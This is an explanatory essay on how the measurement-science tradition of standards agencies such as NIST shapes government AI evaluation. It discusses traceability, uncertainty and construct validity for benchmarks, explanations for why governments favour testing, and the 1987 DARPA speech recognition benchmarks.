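# How the measurement-science tradition of standards agencies shapes government AI evaluation

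## What do national measurement institutes do, and what would it mean to measure an AI system?

Since 2023, a number of governments have set up public bodies to work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these bodies prioritize evaluation, which includes testing AI systems, studying how to test them, and writing guidance for others who test them. In the United States, this work is done by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory that Congress founded in 1901 to standardize the country's measurements. NIST specializes in metrology, the science of measurement, which involves defining what is to be measured, measuring it, and stating how uncertain the result is. Metrologists developed their concepts by measuring physical quantities such as mass, length and voltage, and the concepts are easiest to learn from those examples before applying them to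 software.

### A shop scale

NIST's *How Do You Know If Grocery Store Scales Are Accurate?* describes how American inspectors check these scales, and their routine includes most of what a metrologist would ask for.

The measurand is the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine. For the bananas, it is the mass of the fruit, so the shop has to deduct the weight of the plastic bag and the twist tie. For frozen shrimp, it is the mass of the shrimp without the ice. Inspectors thaw random packages to make sure that customers aren't paying for ice, because even a perfectly accurate weight for the frozen package would include it.

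The scale also needs a reference. The inspector brings field standard weights, usually in steps of one, two and five pounds, and loads the scale up to its capacity, which is 30 pounds for most grocery scales. Moisture and wear alter these weights slightly, so the state laboratory periodically compares them with its working standards. It calibrates the working standards against reference weights supplied by NIST, and occasionally sends those back to NIST for comparison with the official kilogram. Until 2019, a piece of platinum-iridium defined the kilogram. Scientists now define it through a constant of nature, which makes little difference to weighing groceries.

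In metrology, a measurement result is traceable if an unbroken chain of comparisons, each with its own uncertainty, links it to an agreed reference. *Metrological Traceability Frequently Asked Questions and NIST Policy* (Possolo, Bruce and Watters, 2021) applies the term only to measurement results, not to scales or laboratories, and requires whoever provides a result to document the whole chain. Having NIST calibrate an instrument is therefore not enough to make its results traceable.

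Measurement uncertainty is a stated range or spread showing how far a measured value may lie from the quantity intended. In its fullest form it is a probability distribution over the values that the measurand might have. Uncertainty grows along the chain, because every copy of a weight adds some. When the errors at the different steps are independent, the usual rule is to add their squares and take the root:

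u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃²)

With hypothetical uncertainties of 1, 3 and 10 milligrams in three successive comparisons, the combined uncertainty is √110, or about 10.5 milligrams. Nearly all of it comes from the third comparison, so spending money to improve the other two would barely reduce the total.

How much uncertainty is tolerable depends on the purchase. An error of a hundredth of a pound costs $10 on truffles at $1,000 a pound, but almost nothing on bananas. Traceability alone does not limit the size of the uncertainty, so a fully traceable result may still be unfit for its purpose, as Possolo and colleagues point out.

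### Why states founded measurement institutes

A national metrology institute keeps a country's measurement standards and sits at the top of the chain. *Common Metrology Terms and Phrases Explained*, from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), describes these institutes as the highest authorities on measurement science in their countries. The institutes work with BIPM, established by an 1875 treaty, to keep national standards in line with the International System of Units (SI), which has seven base units, including the second, the metre and the kilogram.

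Most of the older institutes were founded within a few years of one another. Germany's came first, in 1887, on the initiative of Werner von Siemens and the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, according to the institute, now called the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB). Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) followed in 1900. The American institute dates from March 1901, the French one (LNE) from July 1901 and the Japanese one from 1903, according to *Measurement Services and the Role of an NMI* (Olthoff, 2024), a talk by NIST's chief metrologist.

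The motive was largely commercial. An American engineer quoted in NIST's *The Founding* complained that he had to deal with eight "authoritative" values for the gallon. Electrical firms kept ending up in court because there were no agreed units, and American instruments had to go abroad for calibration. Some people resisted because they did not want Washington telling manufacturers what to do, about standards or anything else. Foreign competition seems to have decided the matter. NIST (2009) describes the country's measurement infrastructure at the time as "second-rate" beside that of Britain and Germany. The British were worried too. According to NPL (2023), when the Prince of Wales opened NPL in 1902, he tied the laboratory to the preservation of the nation's "commercial supremacy".

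National measurement institutes did more than maintain units from early on. The Science Museum Group's *National Physical Laboratory* lists NPL's founding purposes as verifying instruments, testing materials and determining physical constants. By 1907 its staff were testing taximeters, about 10,000 a year at the peak, and in 1908 they were working on aeroplanes and airships. So there is precedent for a measurement institute testing a complicated commercial product, though a taximeter is easier to test in one respect, because everyone agrees what it should display.

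NIST is now by far the largest of these institutes. Olthoff put its budget at roughly $1.2 billion and its staff at 3,300, against $280 million and 2,100 at PTB and $200 million and 1,300 at NPL. Much of the difference comes from work well beyond weights and measures. Olthoff's slides showed AI, cybersecurity and quantum computing growing from a single root, NIST's role as the national measurement institute, which he called its only unique role. He was making a case for the measurement work, and warned in the same talk that 60% of the calibration staff in one division were eligible to retire. But the talk is good evidence that Olthoff, NIST's senior metrologist, saw its AI work as an extension of what the agency already was.

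### Two kinds of standard, and no power to impose either

The word "standard" has two meanings in this field, and discussions of AI mix the two. A measurement standard embodies a quantity. It is often a physical object, such as a reference weight or one of the atomic clocks that NIST says are the basis for civilian time in the United States. A documentary standard is an agreed, written specification or procedure that may define terms, set dimensions or specify a test method.

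The Baltimore fire of 1904 shows what a documentary standard is for. The fire burned more than 1,500 buildings, and crews came to help from Washington and as far away as New York, but few of their hoses fitted the city's hydrants. The crews needed an agreed coupling size, which more precise measurement could not have provided. The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, had already collected more than 600 sizes and variations of coupling, and after the fire it helped choose a national standard.

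When officials speak of "AI standards", they nearly always mean documents like that one. AI has no equivalent of the kilogram. NIST has plenty of experience with standards documents. Olthoff counted more than 440 of its technical staff on the committees of over 105 standards organisations.

NIST's legal mission covers both kinds. Congress created the National Bureau of Standards by an Act of 3 March 1901, then renamed it and widened its job in August 1988. Under *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, NIST is a "science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory" within the Department of Commerce. It keeps the national standards of measurement, helps industry develop measurement methods, and coordinates federal agencies' use of standards written by private bodies. Congress gave it mostly economic purposes, foremost the competitiveness of American industry, but also listed public safety among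 the things that good measurement supports.

That list does not include regulation. Possolo and colleagues describe NIST as a non-regulatory agency. In the case of the shop scale, state and local inspectors test it and put the approval seal on it under state law, while NIST supplies reference weights, trains inspectors and helps draft model laws that legislatures may adopt or change. Other countries divide the work in a similar way. The material for World Metrology Day in 2026 distinguishes the national institutes, which advance measurement science, from the legal metrology authorities, which enforce the rules.

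NIST vouches for the traceability of a result only if it provided the result itself, either directly or through an official programme. For any other result, the provider has to support the claim of traceability, and the user has to judge it. NIST also does not approve or endorse products, and it forbids companies to use its test results in advertising to imply that it does.

### From the scale to the test score

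Metrologists' own definitions of measurement do not exclude software. The definition in NIST's quality manual, which Possolo and colleagues reproduce, covers computational as well as experimental processes and "virtual" as well as material objects. It requires a comparison with a standard, an estimate of some property and an evaluation of the uncertainty, all in support of a decision. It is unclear whether anyone can meet these requirements for an AI system.

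Most attempts to measure an AI system begin with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. NIST has run benchmarks since the 1980s, when they covered speech recognition. Evaluation is a broader term for any structured test of a system's abilities, safety or effects. Besides benchmarks, it includes red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and studies with human users, which might test whether AI helps people do realistic biology lab work.

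Suppose a model answers 63 of 100 mathematics problems correctly, and its developer reports a score of 63% for "mathematical reasoning". *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* uses mathematical reasoning as its example of a common fault: the benchmark measures accuracy at answering mathematics problems, but the claim is about reasoning. Keller, Steed and Bergman wrote the paper for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as NIST's AI testing centre was called from June 2025.

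A metrologist would ask what the measurand is. The 2012 edition of the field's international vocabulary defines it as the "quantity intended to be measured". According to the commentary *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, analysts must therefore think clearly about what they are going to measure and state it at the start of any publication. The measurand for the mathematics score could be at least three things: the model's accuracy on these particular 100 problems, its accuracy on all problems of the same kind, or its ability to reason mathematically. The same 63 could be a measurement of any of them, with a different uncertainty in each case.

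If the intended quantity is accuracy on these 100 problems, the uncertainty is small. It comes mainly from many models' answers varying from run to run, and repeated runs will show how much. If the quantity is accuracy on all problems of that kind, the 100 are a sample, and another sample would have given another score. The usual formula for the spread of such a count, √(np(1 − p)), gives √(100 × 0.63 × 0.37), or about 5. The result is then 63 give or take 5, so a score of 68 from another model is weak evidence that the other model is better. With 1,000 problems, the spread falls to about 1.5 percentage points. Keller and colleagues complain that some presentations of benchmark results leave out even this basic estimate of uncertainty.

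The formula covers only sampling error. Scores can also shift with the wording of the prompt and the design of the task, and if a second AI system marks the answers, its mistakes affect the result too. These effects belong in the uncertainty, just as wear on an inspector's weights does, but they are much harder to quantify.

Finding a reference is more awkward still, as counting blood cells shows. A technician who finds 63 neutrophils among 100 white blood cells has made a count, and by convention counts are traceable to the number one. Possolo and colleagues regard this as trivial and argue that counting takes two standards. One is the whole numbers, and the other is a standard for what is being counted, in this case a description of the typical neutrophil with enough pictures to cover its varieties. The second standard lies outside the SI, so the result can only be traceable to a reference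 that the relevant community recognises and accepts.

A benchmark score is also a count, so the same reasoning applies. Its reference would have to include an agreed definition of the relevant kind of mathematics problem and of a correct answer. Metrology already uses references of this sort. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is based on ten minerals, from talc to diamond, and on testing which stone scratches which. Its numbers put minerals in order, but the gaps between them have no meaning. Benchmark scores may well be similar. A model that scores 80 has solved twice as many problems as one that scores 40, but that doesn't mean it reasons twice as well.

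An AI test could use several kinds of reference. NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* proposes that the institutes supply standard data sets of assured quality for companies to test their systems against. Keller and colleagues want human baselines, such as the accuracy of expert physicians for comparison with that of a diagnostic tool. The reference could also be an agreed procedure, since NIST's national standard for some quantities is already a conventional method.

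A certified reference material has to stay stable for a stated period. Unlike a brass weight, a benchmark can stop measuring the same quantity once it is public, even if its questions haven't changed. The questions can end up in the data that developers use to train the next model, which may then do well because it has seen the answers. Evaluators call this problem train-test overlap, and CAISI lists how to determine its extent as an open question.

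The last candidate is the ability to reason, and formulas for sampling error can't establish whether a test measures it. That is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where concepts such as intelligence also have no physical reference. A score can be repeatable and have accurate error bars but still lack construct validity, just as the exact weight of a frozen packet of shrimp isn't the weight of the shrimp. Thawing the shrimp solves that problem, but to measure reasoning, people first have to agree on what they mean by it and then show that success on the test goes with success elsewhere. Metrologists have long experience with the first step, stating the measurand, but less with the second.

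NPL is keen to have metrology institutes involved in AI, but it would leave continuing conformity assessment (checking that products go on meeting requirements) and other governance work largely to regulators or specialised bodies. It also doubts that most institutes have the in-house expertise to study AI's social effects. NIST has a similar portfolio. Its *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) lists fundamental research, applied research, measurement science for testing and evaluation, and voluntary standards and guidelines.

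That is what one would expect of a measurement laboratory, but governments had other options. They could have favoured licensing, which requires developers to get permission before releasing a system; investigating incidents, as happens after an air crash; or alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Yet most governments give evaluation the highest priority, and it isn't obvious why.

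## What could explain the weight governments give to evaluation, and how could the explanations be told apart?

Four explanations are plausible. Governments may have inherited the emphasis on evaluation from the agencies that took on the work. They may have chosen it because they needed facts about AI before they could do anything else. Evaluation may have been the easiest thing to agree on politically. Or AI researchers and companies may already have relied on testing, and governments copied them. The theory behind these explanations comes mostly from work in economic history, political science and sociology on things like typewriters and dams, so applying it to AI agencies takes some inference.

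### Inheritance

The inheritance explanation rests on path dependence, in which early and partly accidental steps make it harder and harder to change course later. The standard example is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his machine because its typebars kept jamming. Remington, the arms maker that took over manufacturing in 1873, moved the R so that salesmen could type TYPE WRITER from a single row. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and some rival designs had no typebars to jam. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

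David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s and suited the Remington keyboard from the start. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted machines that most typists could use, so each new user made QWERTY a better choice for the next. Retraining typists was expensive, but manufacturers could by then change a keyboard cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists. Similarly, when a new subject such as AI safety arrives at a government agency, managers may find it cheaper to fit the subject to their staff's skills than to hire different staff.

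A simple model called the Pólya urn shows why early events matter so much. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, starts with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after a second red it is 3/4. The probability of starting with four reds is therefore

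1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 = 1/5

A fair coin has only a 1/16 chance of coming up heads four times in a row. Later draws hardly change the mix in the urn, since adding a red ball to 500 of each colour raises the share of red by about 0.05 percentage points. The mix settles down, but nobody can predict the final shares. In the stronger version that David uses, one colour eventually takes over completely. AI agencies look more like the first version, where both colours remain, because they do other work besides evaluation.

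Pierson, a political scientist, reserves the term "path dependence" for self-reinforcing processes like these, in which switching to a once plausible alternative keeps getting harder. He takes four causes from the economist Brian Arthur, and an agency such as NIST offers plausible examples of each. The first is set-up costs, since a good set of test data is expensive to build but cheap to reuse. The second is learning by doing, since staff who have run tests for years will run the next one better than they would run an accident investigation. The third is coordination, because companies that have built their procedures around an agency's tests want the agency to keep those tests. The fourth is self-fulfilling expectations. If Congress and industry expect the next testing job to go to NIST because of its reputation for neutrality, people who want to do that work will apply there.

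Pierson argues that changing course is harder in politics than in business. An inefficient firm loses customers to its competitors, but a public agency seldom has competitors. Politicians face the drawbacks of a change immediately and may have left office before the benefits arrive. The people who design institutions often deliberately make them hard to change, in case their opponents win the next election. NIST's mission is in the U.S. Code, so it would take an Act of Congress to turn NIST into a regulator.

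People may also stay on a path out of habit, without weighing the alternatives. Sarigil's *Showing the path to path dependence* treats habit as a separate mechanism from calculation and from a sense of what is appropriate. An agency whose staff test things because they always have might keep doing so even if switching were easy.

Economists have disputed the keyboard story. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which a rival layout, Dvorak, was efficient enough to repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. The dispute matters less for AI agencies than it might seem, because inheritance could be the reason governments emphasise evaluation even if evaluation were the best policy available.

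Reversal is possible even under path dependence. Pierson himself gives the example of the British government, which managed to shift to the metric system. Switching costs were fairly low, and the main difficulty was getting everyone to switch at the same time.

The accidental start is a bigger problem for this explanation. Mahoney (2000), in *Path dependence in historical sociology*, counts a sequence as path dependent only if contingent events set it off. In a passage that *Path dependency and contingency* (2012) quotes, he describes these as events that "cannot be explained on the basis of prior historical conditions". If officials put AI safety testing at NIST because NIST was the obvious place for it, that decision wasn't contingent in this sense. The contingent event would have to be earlier, perhaps in how a standards bureau came to run AI benchmarks. Pierson's definition is easier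 to satisfy because it depends on self-reinforcement, not on how the process began.

### Deliberate choice

Officials may have decided that they most needed information. In 2023 the companies that built frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the time, knew far more about them than governments did. A licensing authority would have had to decide, with little information, which models needed a licence and what to require of their developers. Testing could start at once and would train people a future regulator would need, and a government could easily drop it later.

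A made-up example shows when it makes sense to gather information before acting. Suppose officials see a 10% chance that a new class of models is dangerous. If dangerous models go unregulated, they will cause a loss of 100 units. Requiring licenses would prevent that loss but cause a loss of 20 units whether or not the models are dangerous. Without a test, doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10 units, which is less than 20, so officials do nothing. With a perfect test, they would require licenses only if the models were dangerous, for an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2 units. The test is therefore worth up to 8 units to them.

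Real tests make mistakes, so they are worth less than that. A test is worth nothing for this purpose if no result would change what anyone does, for example because licensing is politically impossible and companies would ignore the findings. Anyone who favours this explanation therefore needs to say which decisions the results were supposed to inform.

We also can't infer why governments favour evaluation from the benefits it brings. Pierson warns against assuming that an institution exists because it does something useful. It may have begun by accident, or for reasons that have since disappeared, so "we have to go back and look". For AI, that means looking for evidence that officials compared evaluation with the alternatives before they chose it. A good argument for evaluation written afterwards is only weak evidence of why they chose it.

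### Political convenience

Evaluation is easy to agree on. A test by a non-regulatory agency doesn't oblige a company to do anything, and companies may welcome it because it gives legislators a reason to put off stricter rules. A new government can also keep the testers but change what they test for, moving them to national security or competitiveness if it dislikes talk of safety.

Testing also produces results that officials can show within an election cycle. Pierson quotes David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 refused to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. An official who thinks like that would be reluctant to support alignment research, which might take many years to produce results.

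A less cynical version of this explanation is that officials need numbers to protect themselves. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, restates the argument of his book *Trust in Numbers* (1995). Porter, a historian of science, thinks experts turn to strict numerical rules when other people don't trust their judgment. Unlike experts in a secure position, who can say what they think, those who are open to attack need a procedure that seems to leave nothing to their discretion.

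One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. Early in the twentieth century, according to the abstract of *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone. A 1936 Act then required any flood-control project to have a favourable ratio of benefits to costs. Railways and electricity companies, which objected to government competition, challenged the figures at congressional hearings.

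The fights between agencies were worse. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California, and their methods of calculating benefits gave contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps and President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the agencies fought openly for more than ten years. According to Porter, uniform methods came to seem the only way to avoid another such fight.

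Officials who judge AI models are similarly exposed, because they deal with rich companies and with politicians who disagree about whether the risks are real. A score from a published procedure is easier to defend than a statement that their experts think a model is dangerous. On this view, the appeal of numbers owes little to physics or physicists. In the interview *The Greatest Number*, Florin and Porter discuss whether the professions borrowed quantification from the natural sciences, and Porter replies that it arose in a variety of institutions, "never simply by imitating science".

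The pressure to quantify may also differ between countries. Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust* contrasts Britain's closed and informal style of regulation with the open, quantitative and adversarial American one. If that contrast still holds, British officials would need published AI scores less than American officials do, and would rely more on private discussions with companies.

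The history of the Corps also shows why numbers may not stay convenient. The Corps first used its ratio to defend projects, but the ratio later became a legal requirement they had to meet. A legislature could likewise make an AI test score a legal requirement, and companies that are happy with voluntary testing might then contest every detail of the method.

### A common source

Governments may have taken their emphasis on evaluation from the AI field. Researchers had long compared AI systems by benchmark, and leading companies adopted safety policies that tie stronger safeguards to test results. A government starting an AI safety body would have found far more tools, vocabulary and experienced people ready for evaluation than for licensing.

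DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, ask why organisations in the same field become more alike even as the people in them try to change them. Their answer includes three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from those who control resources or legitimacy. Under mimetic pressure, people who are unsure what works copy someone who seems to know. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members take the same training and standards from one employer to the next.

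All of these could have acted on AI agencies. The agencies needed companies to give them access to models, which is easier to get for the kind of testing that companies already do. Nobody had a proven way to make advanced AI safe, so it was reasonable to copy another organisation's tests. Few people could do the work, and many of them would have learned it in the same companies and research groups, where people normally settle arguments about a model by running an evaluation.

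In the United States this explanation is hard to separate from inheritance, because NIST's own early benchmarks may have helped create the culture that AI researchers later brought back to the agency. The two should be easier to separate in countries where no measurement institute took part.

### What to look for

More than one of these explanations could be true. Politicians might have picked testing because it was convenient, and switching might then have become harder, which kept their successors to it. But each explanation suggests different predictions about timing, the host agency, the content of the agenda and what happens after a change of government. The predictions below are inferences from the theorists' arguments, and the theorists did not make them.

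| Explanation | Timing | Host agency | Content of the agenda | After a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | The agenda continues testing work that predates concern about AI safety | Measurement institutes emphasise measurement more than other hosts do | Reference data, uncertainty and voluntary standards, with little that is new to the host | Methods persist, and changing them is slow and expensive |
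| Deliberate choice | Officials compare the options first, and evaluation loses ground as facts come in | Whichever body can get the facts soonest, even a new one | Questions whose answers would change a decision | Priorities change if the new government needs other facts |
| Political convenience | Testing begins when the public wants action but legislators can't agree on rules | A body without regulatory powers | Voluntary tests on subjects that few people object to | Testing survives under new names and with new subjects |
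| Common source | Government agendas follow research and company practice | The host makes little difference | Benchmarks and terms from AI companies and researchers | The agenda follows the field more than the election |

If testing survives a change of government, that fits both inheritance and convenience, so it does little to tell them apart. Whether the methods survive is more informative. Under inheritance, methods would be harder to change than the subjects of testing, because much of the difficulty of switching lies in staff, data and procedures. A politician who only wants a convenient policy has no particular reason to care about methods. A better test of convenience is a result that would cost a company a lot of money. Politicians who like testing because it imposes no obligations would soften or ignore such a result, while those who wanted the information would act on it.

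Vocabulary helps to tell inheritance apart from a common source. Any organization that tests AI is likely to use benchmarks, whatever its history. But few AI researchers would ask for a measurand or a traceable reference, so these terms in a government agenda probably came from metrologists. The terms might still be used only for show, so it matters whether the agency does anything differently because of them, such as reporting an uncertainty with every score.

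If governments deliberately chose to gather information first, they should eventually act on it. That explanation would look increasingly weak if evaluation kept the same share of the budget year after year and no decision ever depended on the results. Its supporters could reply that AI models change so fast that the information keeps going out of date. That is a fair reply, but it makes their explanation much harder to refute.

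### The selection problem

A match between hosts and agendas can't show by itself that measurement institutes pull AI policy towards measurement, because governments may pick hosts to suit the agendas they already have. This is the selection problem. Suppose ten governments set up AI safety bodies. Six want evaluation and give the work to their measurement institutes, while the other four want binding rules and give it to regulators. Host and agenda would match perfectly even though the institutes had no influence.

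The match doesn't rule out inheritance either. Officials wondering what to do about AI will ask existing agencies what is possible, and the staff of a measurement laboratory will mostly suggest measurements. An agency's history may therefore lead a government to want evaluation before it has chosen an agency to host the work. Pierson similarly writes that people in politics filter information through their existing "mental maps", screening out what doesn't fit.

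Researchers could best avoid this problem by finding a government that chose its host for an unrelated reason, such as a minister's portfolio or a tight deadline. If a measurement institute got the job that way and still made it about measurement, its heritage would be a likely cause. A government that asked such an institute for something other than evaluation would be almost as useful. If it asked for ethical guidance and the staff produced test methods, that would support the inheritance explanation. Even where a government did ask for evaluation, researchers can compare its instructions with the agenda that followed. A minister may ask for tests but is unlikely to ask for traceability, so if traceability is on the agenda, it probably came from the host.

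Another weakness of comparing countries is that there are few of them and they influence one another. The international network of government AI safety institutes has ten members. If one government adopts evaluation and three copy it, that is closer to one observation than to four. Records of individual decisions may therefore be more useful than a count of countries, especially if they show whether officials chose evaluation before or after they chose a host, and what else they considered.

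## How did a standards bureau come to run AI benchmarks in the 1980s?

NIST's first AI tests were of speech recognition. The field had lost most of its American funding in the 1970s, partly because of John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive. In 1966 Pierce's committee at the National Academy of Sciences published a polite but pessimistic report on machine translation. In 1969 he wrote a much ruder letter about speech recognition to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*.

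Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a Japanese retrospective that takes its title from the letter, summarises Pierce's argument that people catch only a small part of what they seem to hear and supply the rest from memory. On a noisy train, native speakers of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't. Pierce concluded that a machine that could transcribe whatever anyone said would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language, which he thought was a long way off. He also thought the researchers learned nothing reliable from the elaborate systems they built. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," he wrote. He compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline.

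Bell Labs stopped its own speech recognition research for several years. The field's main public funder was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based partly on interviews with DARPA and NIST staff, describes one more DARPA attempt at speech recognition from 1972 to 1975 and then very little until the mid-1980s.

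DARPA had demanded little of the researchers it funded. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its early computing programmes, believed in funding "people, not projects", and later programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work they paid for. According to a history that Koch and Peterson quote, they relied on "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at meetings. For speech recognition to get funding again, someone had to find a better way to tell whether it was making progress.

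Accounts differ on who originated the benchmarks. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) credits Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, with restarting the funding by emphasising evaluation. Church and Hestness think no other kind of programme could have been funded at the time, at least in America. Koch and Peterson trace the idea to Wayne's colleague Allen Sears, who had a small budget in 1985 and proposed a contest on data that competitors had never seen. In their account, Wayne arrived from the National Security Agency, saw the potential and organised the first contest in 1987.

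The documents fit the second version somewhat better. A DARPA draft on evaluating AI technology is dated 6 December 1985. *Speech Recognition* (Baumann, 1986) collects the papers of a February 1986 workshop and covers the period from September 1985. So DARPA had resumed work on speech recognition, and was thinking about tests, slightly before 1986, the usual date for the restart. Whoever had the idea, the plan needed a neutral party to handle the test data and the scores, and DARPA turned to the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), as NIST was then called.

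### What the bureau brought

David Pallett, who ran the tests at NBS, had been working on the problem before DARPA returned to it. In *Speech recognition performance assessments and available databases*, Baker, Pallett and Bridle (1983) argued that progress in speech recognition depended on measuring performance in controlled experiments. They also argued that customers needed such measurements to decide whether a product was worth its price. This reasoning is closer to the case for accurate shop scales, which protect buyers, than to a funder's worry about wasted grants.

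In the autumn of 1985, Pallett published *Performance Assessment of Automatic Speech Recognizers* in the bureau's research journal. The paper discusses the factors known to affect recognisers and outlines a model for testing them. Pallett used that model for a draft procedure in August 1986, after he and others had discussed DARPA's ideas with Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), the research company BBN and other laboratories. The final version appears in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987).

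The 1987 procedure shows that a recogniser's score can depend on the speaker, how much of the speaker's voice the system has already heard, the microphone, the background noise, the size of the vocabulary and any grammar that limits which words can follow which. Pallett fixed some of these and made the laboratories document others. For example, everyone used the same model of headset microphone, and no other conversation was allowed in the room during live tests.

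### The March 1987 tests

The sentences came from a set of 2,200 that BBN had written for a task called resource management, with naval vocabulary such as PACFLT for the Pacific Fleet. Texas Instruments recorded people reading them. The original plan was to test on 1,200 utterances for each of two conditions. In January 1987 the laboratories, NBS and the DARPA programme manager cut that to 100 each because of the processing time and the performance they expected.

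In the speaker-independent condition, the system had to transcribe speakers it had not been trained on. NBS picked seven men and three women, with ten sentences each, totaling 836 words. NBS had asked another laboratory, SRI, whether any of the candidates were unusual. SRI found that most fell into three groups of similar voices, with three exceptions, including one person who spoke unusually slowly. Pallett included one of the exceptions. In the speaker-dependent condition, the system could train on the speaker's voice first. Four people supplied 25 sentences each for this condition.

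Systems had to process the sentences with and without a grammar. Without one, the perplexity was about 1,000, roughly equivalent to choosing among 1,000 equally likely words at each step.

There were also live tests to approximate a real demonstration. Three "live talkers" visited both CMU and BBN, and each read 30 sentences aloud. Two of them were supposed to wait for the machine to recognise each sentence before reading the next. After half an hour, the machines had recognised only three to five sentences, so the talkers read the rest for processing later.

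Pallett prohibited the laboratories from using the test material to adapt their systems, or from analysing it repeatedly to improve their scores. But he let them re-use it to show the effects of, for example, different grammars and algorithms. He acknowledged that such extensive use "constitutes training on test material" and limits what laboratories could later show with the same sentences. In an early case of train-test overlap, some laboratories had also fitted their grammars to BBN's full set of 2,200 sentences, which included the test sentences.

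BBN had entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical system that learns from recordings how likely each sequence of sounds is. CMU had entered a symbolic system, based on rules. Koch and Peterson report that, to everyone's surprise, the statistical system won narrowly, then decisively the following year. John Makhoul, who worked on BBN's system, said linguists had dismissed the method as "dumb engineering". No later result in the series did more to change how researchers worked than this one, which showed them that statistical methods could beat rules written by experts.

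The 1987 contest was less controlled than that account suggests. CMU reported its scores on recorded speech about a month late, and they were for a different set of 100 sentences. A narrow win on different sentences proves little, so the second year's result is better evidence.

### Counting the mistakes

Before anyone could count mistakes, they had to agree on what a word was. Pallett's rules treat HONG-KONG as one word and BERING STRAIT as two. The date 1987 is three words ("nineteen eighty seven"), but the number 1987 is six. A laboratory that counted differently would get a different score from the same output, so these rules are part of what a metrologist would call defining the measurand.

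The usual measure is the word error rate. Scoring software lines up the system's output with a correct transcript, called the reference, in the way that needs the fewest corrections. It then counts substitutions (a wrong word), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word):

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

If someone says "show all ships in Bering Strait" and the machine prints "show ships in the bearing strait", it has missed "all", added "the" and replaced "Bering" with "bearing". Three errors in a six-word reference make an error rate of 50%. A system that inserts enough extra words can have an error rate above 100%.

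A hypothetical system that made 50 substitutions, 20 deletions and 14 insertions on the 836-word speaker-independent test would have a word error rate of 84/836, or 10.0%. It would also get 766 words right, or 91.6%. The two figures add up to more than 100% because the percentage of correct words ignores insertions. In March 1987 the laboratories only had to report the percentage of words correct. Pallett called a breakdown of the errors valuable but didn't require one.

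They also had to report how many sentences were completely right, which is a much harsher test. If a system got 10% of words wrong at random, it would get only about 41% of sentences right, given an average of 8.36 words per sentence.

The usual formula for sampling error gives the 10% word error rate an uncertainty of about one percentage point. That is too low, because the formula treats the 836 words as independent. A system that handles one speaker's accent badly may get many of that person's words wrong, and there were only ten speakers. In his instructions, Pallett asks for percentages and response times but not for any uncertainty, which is surprising for a measurement laboratory.

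The measure is also crude because a missing "not" counts the same as a missing "the", although losing "not" may reverse the meaning of a sentence. But Pierce had complained that researchers learned nothing clear from their systems, and a crude number that everyone calculated the same way was an improvement.

### The common task method

These tests gave rise to a procedure known as the common task method, or common task framework. First, the sponsor and the researchers agree on a narrow task and an automatic way to score it. Someone then collects data with correct answers. The teams get part of the data to build their systems, and a neutral party holds back the rest. Shortly before the deadline, the teams receive the test inputs and run their systems on them. In 1987, CMU and BBN received their test inputs in the last week of February for a meeting in March. The neutral party scores everyone's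 output by the same rules, and the teams meet to explain what they did and plan the next round.

At first, in March 1987, NBS let each laboratory score its own output with its own software and asked for the data afterwards. It had standard scoring software ready for the next round, in October. In a 1989 progress report, Pallett lists four rounds of tests since March 1987 and names BBN, CMU, SRI and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as participants in the early ones. He expected AT&T Bell Laboratories, where Pierce had worked, to join in February 1989.

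Withholding the test data makes it possible to estimate from a score how a system will perform on new data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that are together sufficient for this: the test data are independent of the systems, they are a random sample of the kind of data the tester cares about, and there are enough of them. The average error on the test is then a fair estimate of the average error on new examples of the same kind. The 1987 tests met these conditions only partly, because some grammars depended on the test sentences and NBS chose the speakers for variety, not purely at random.

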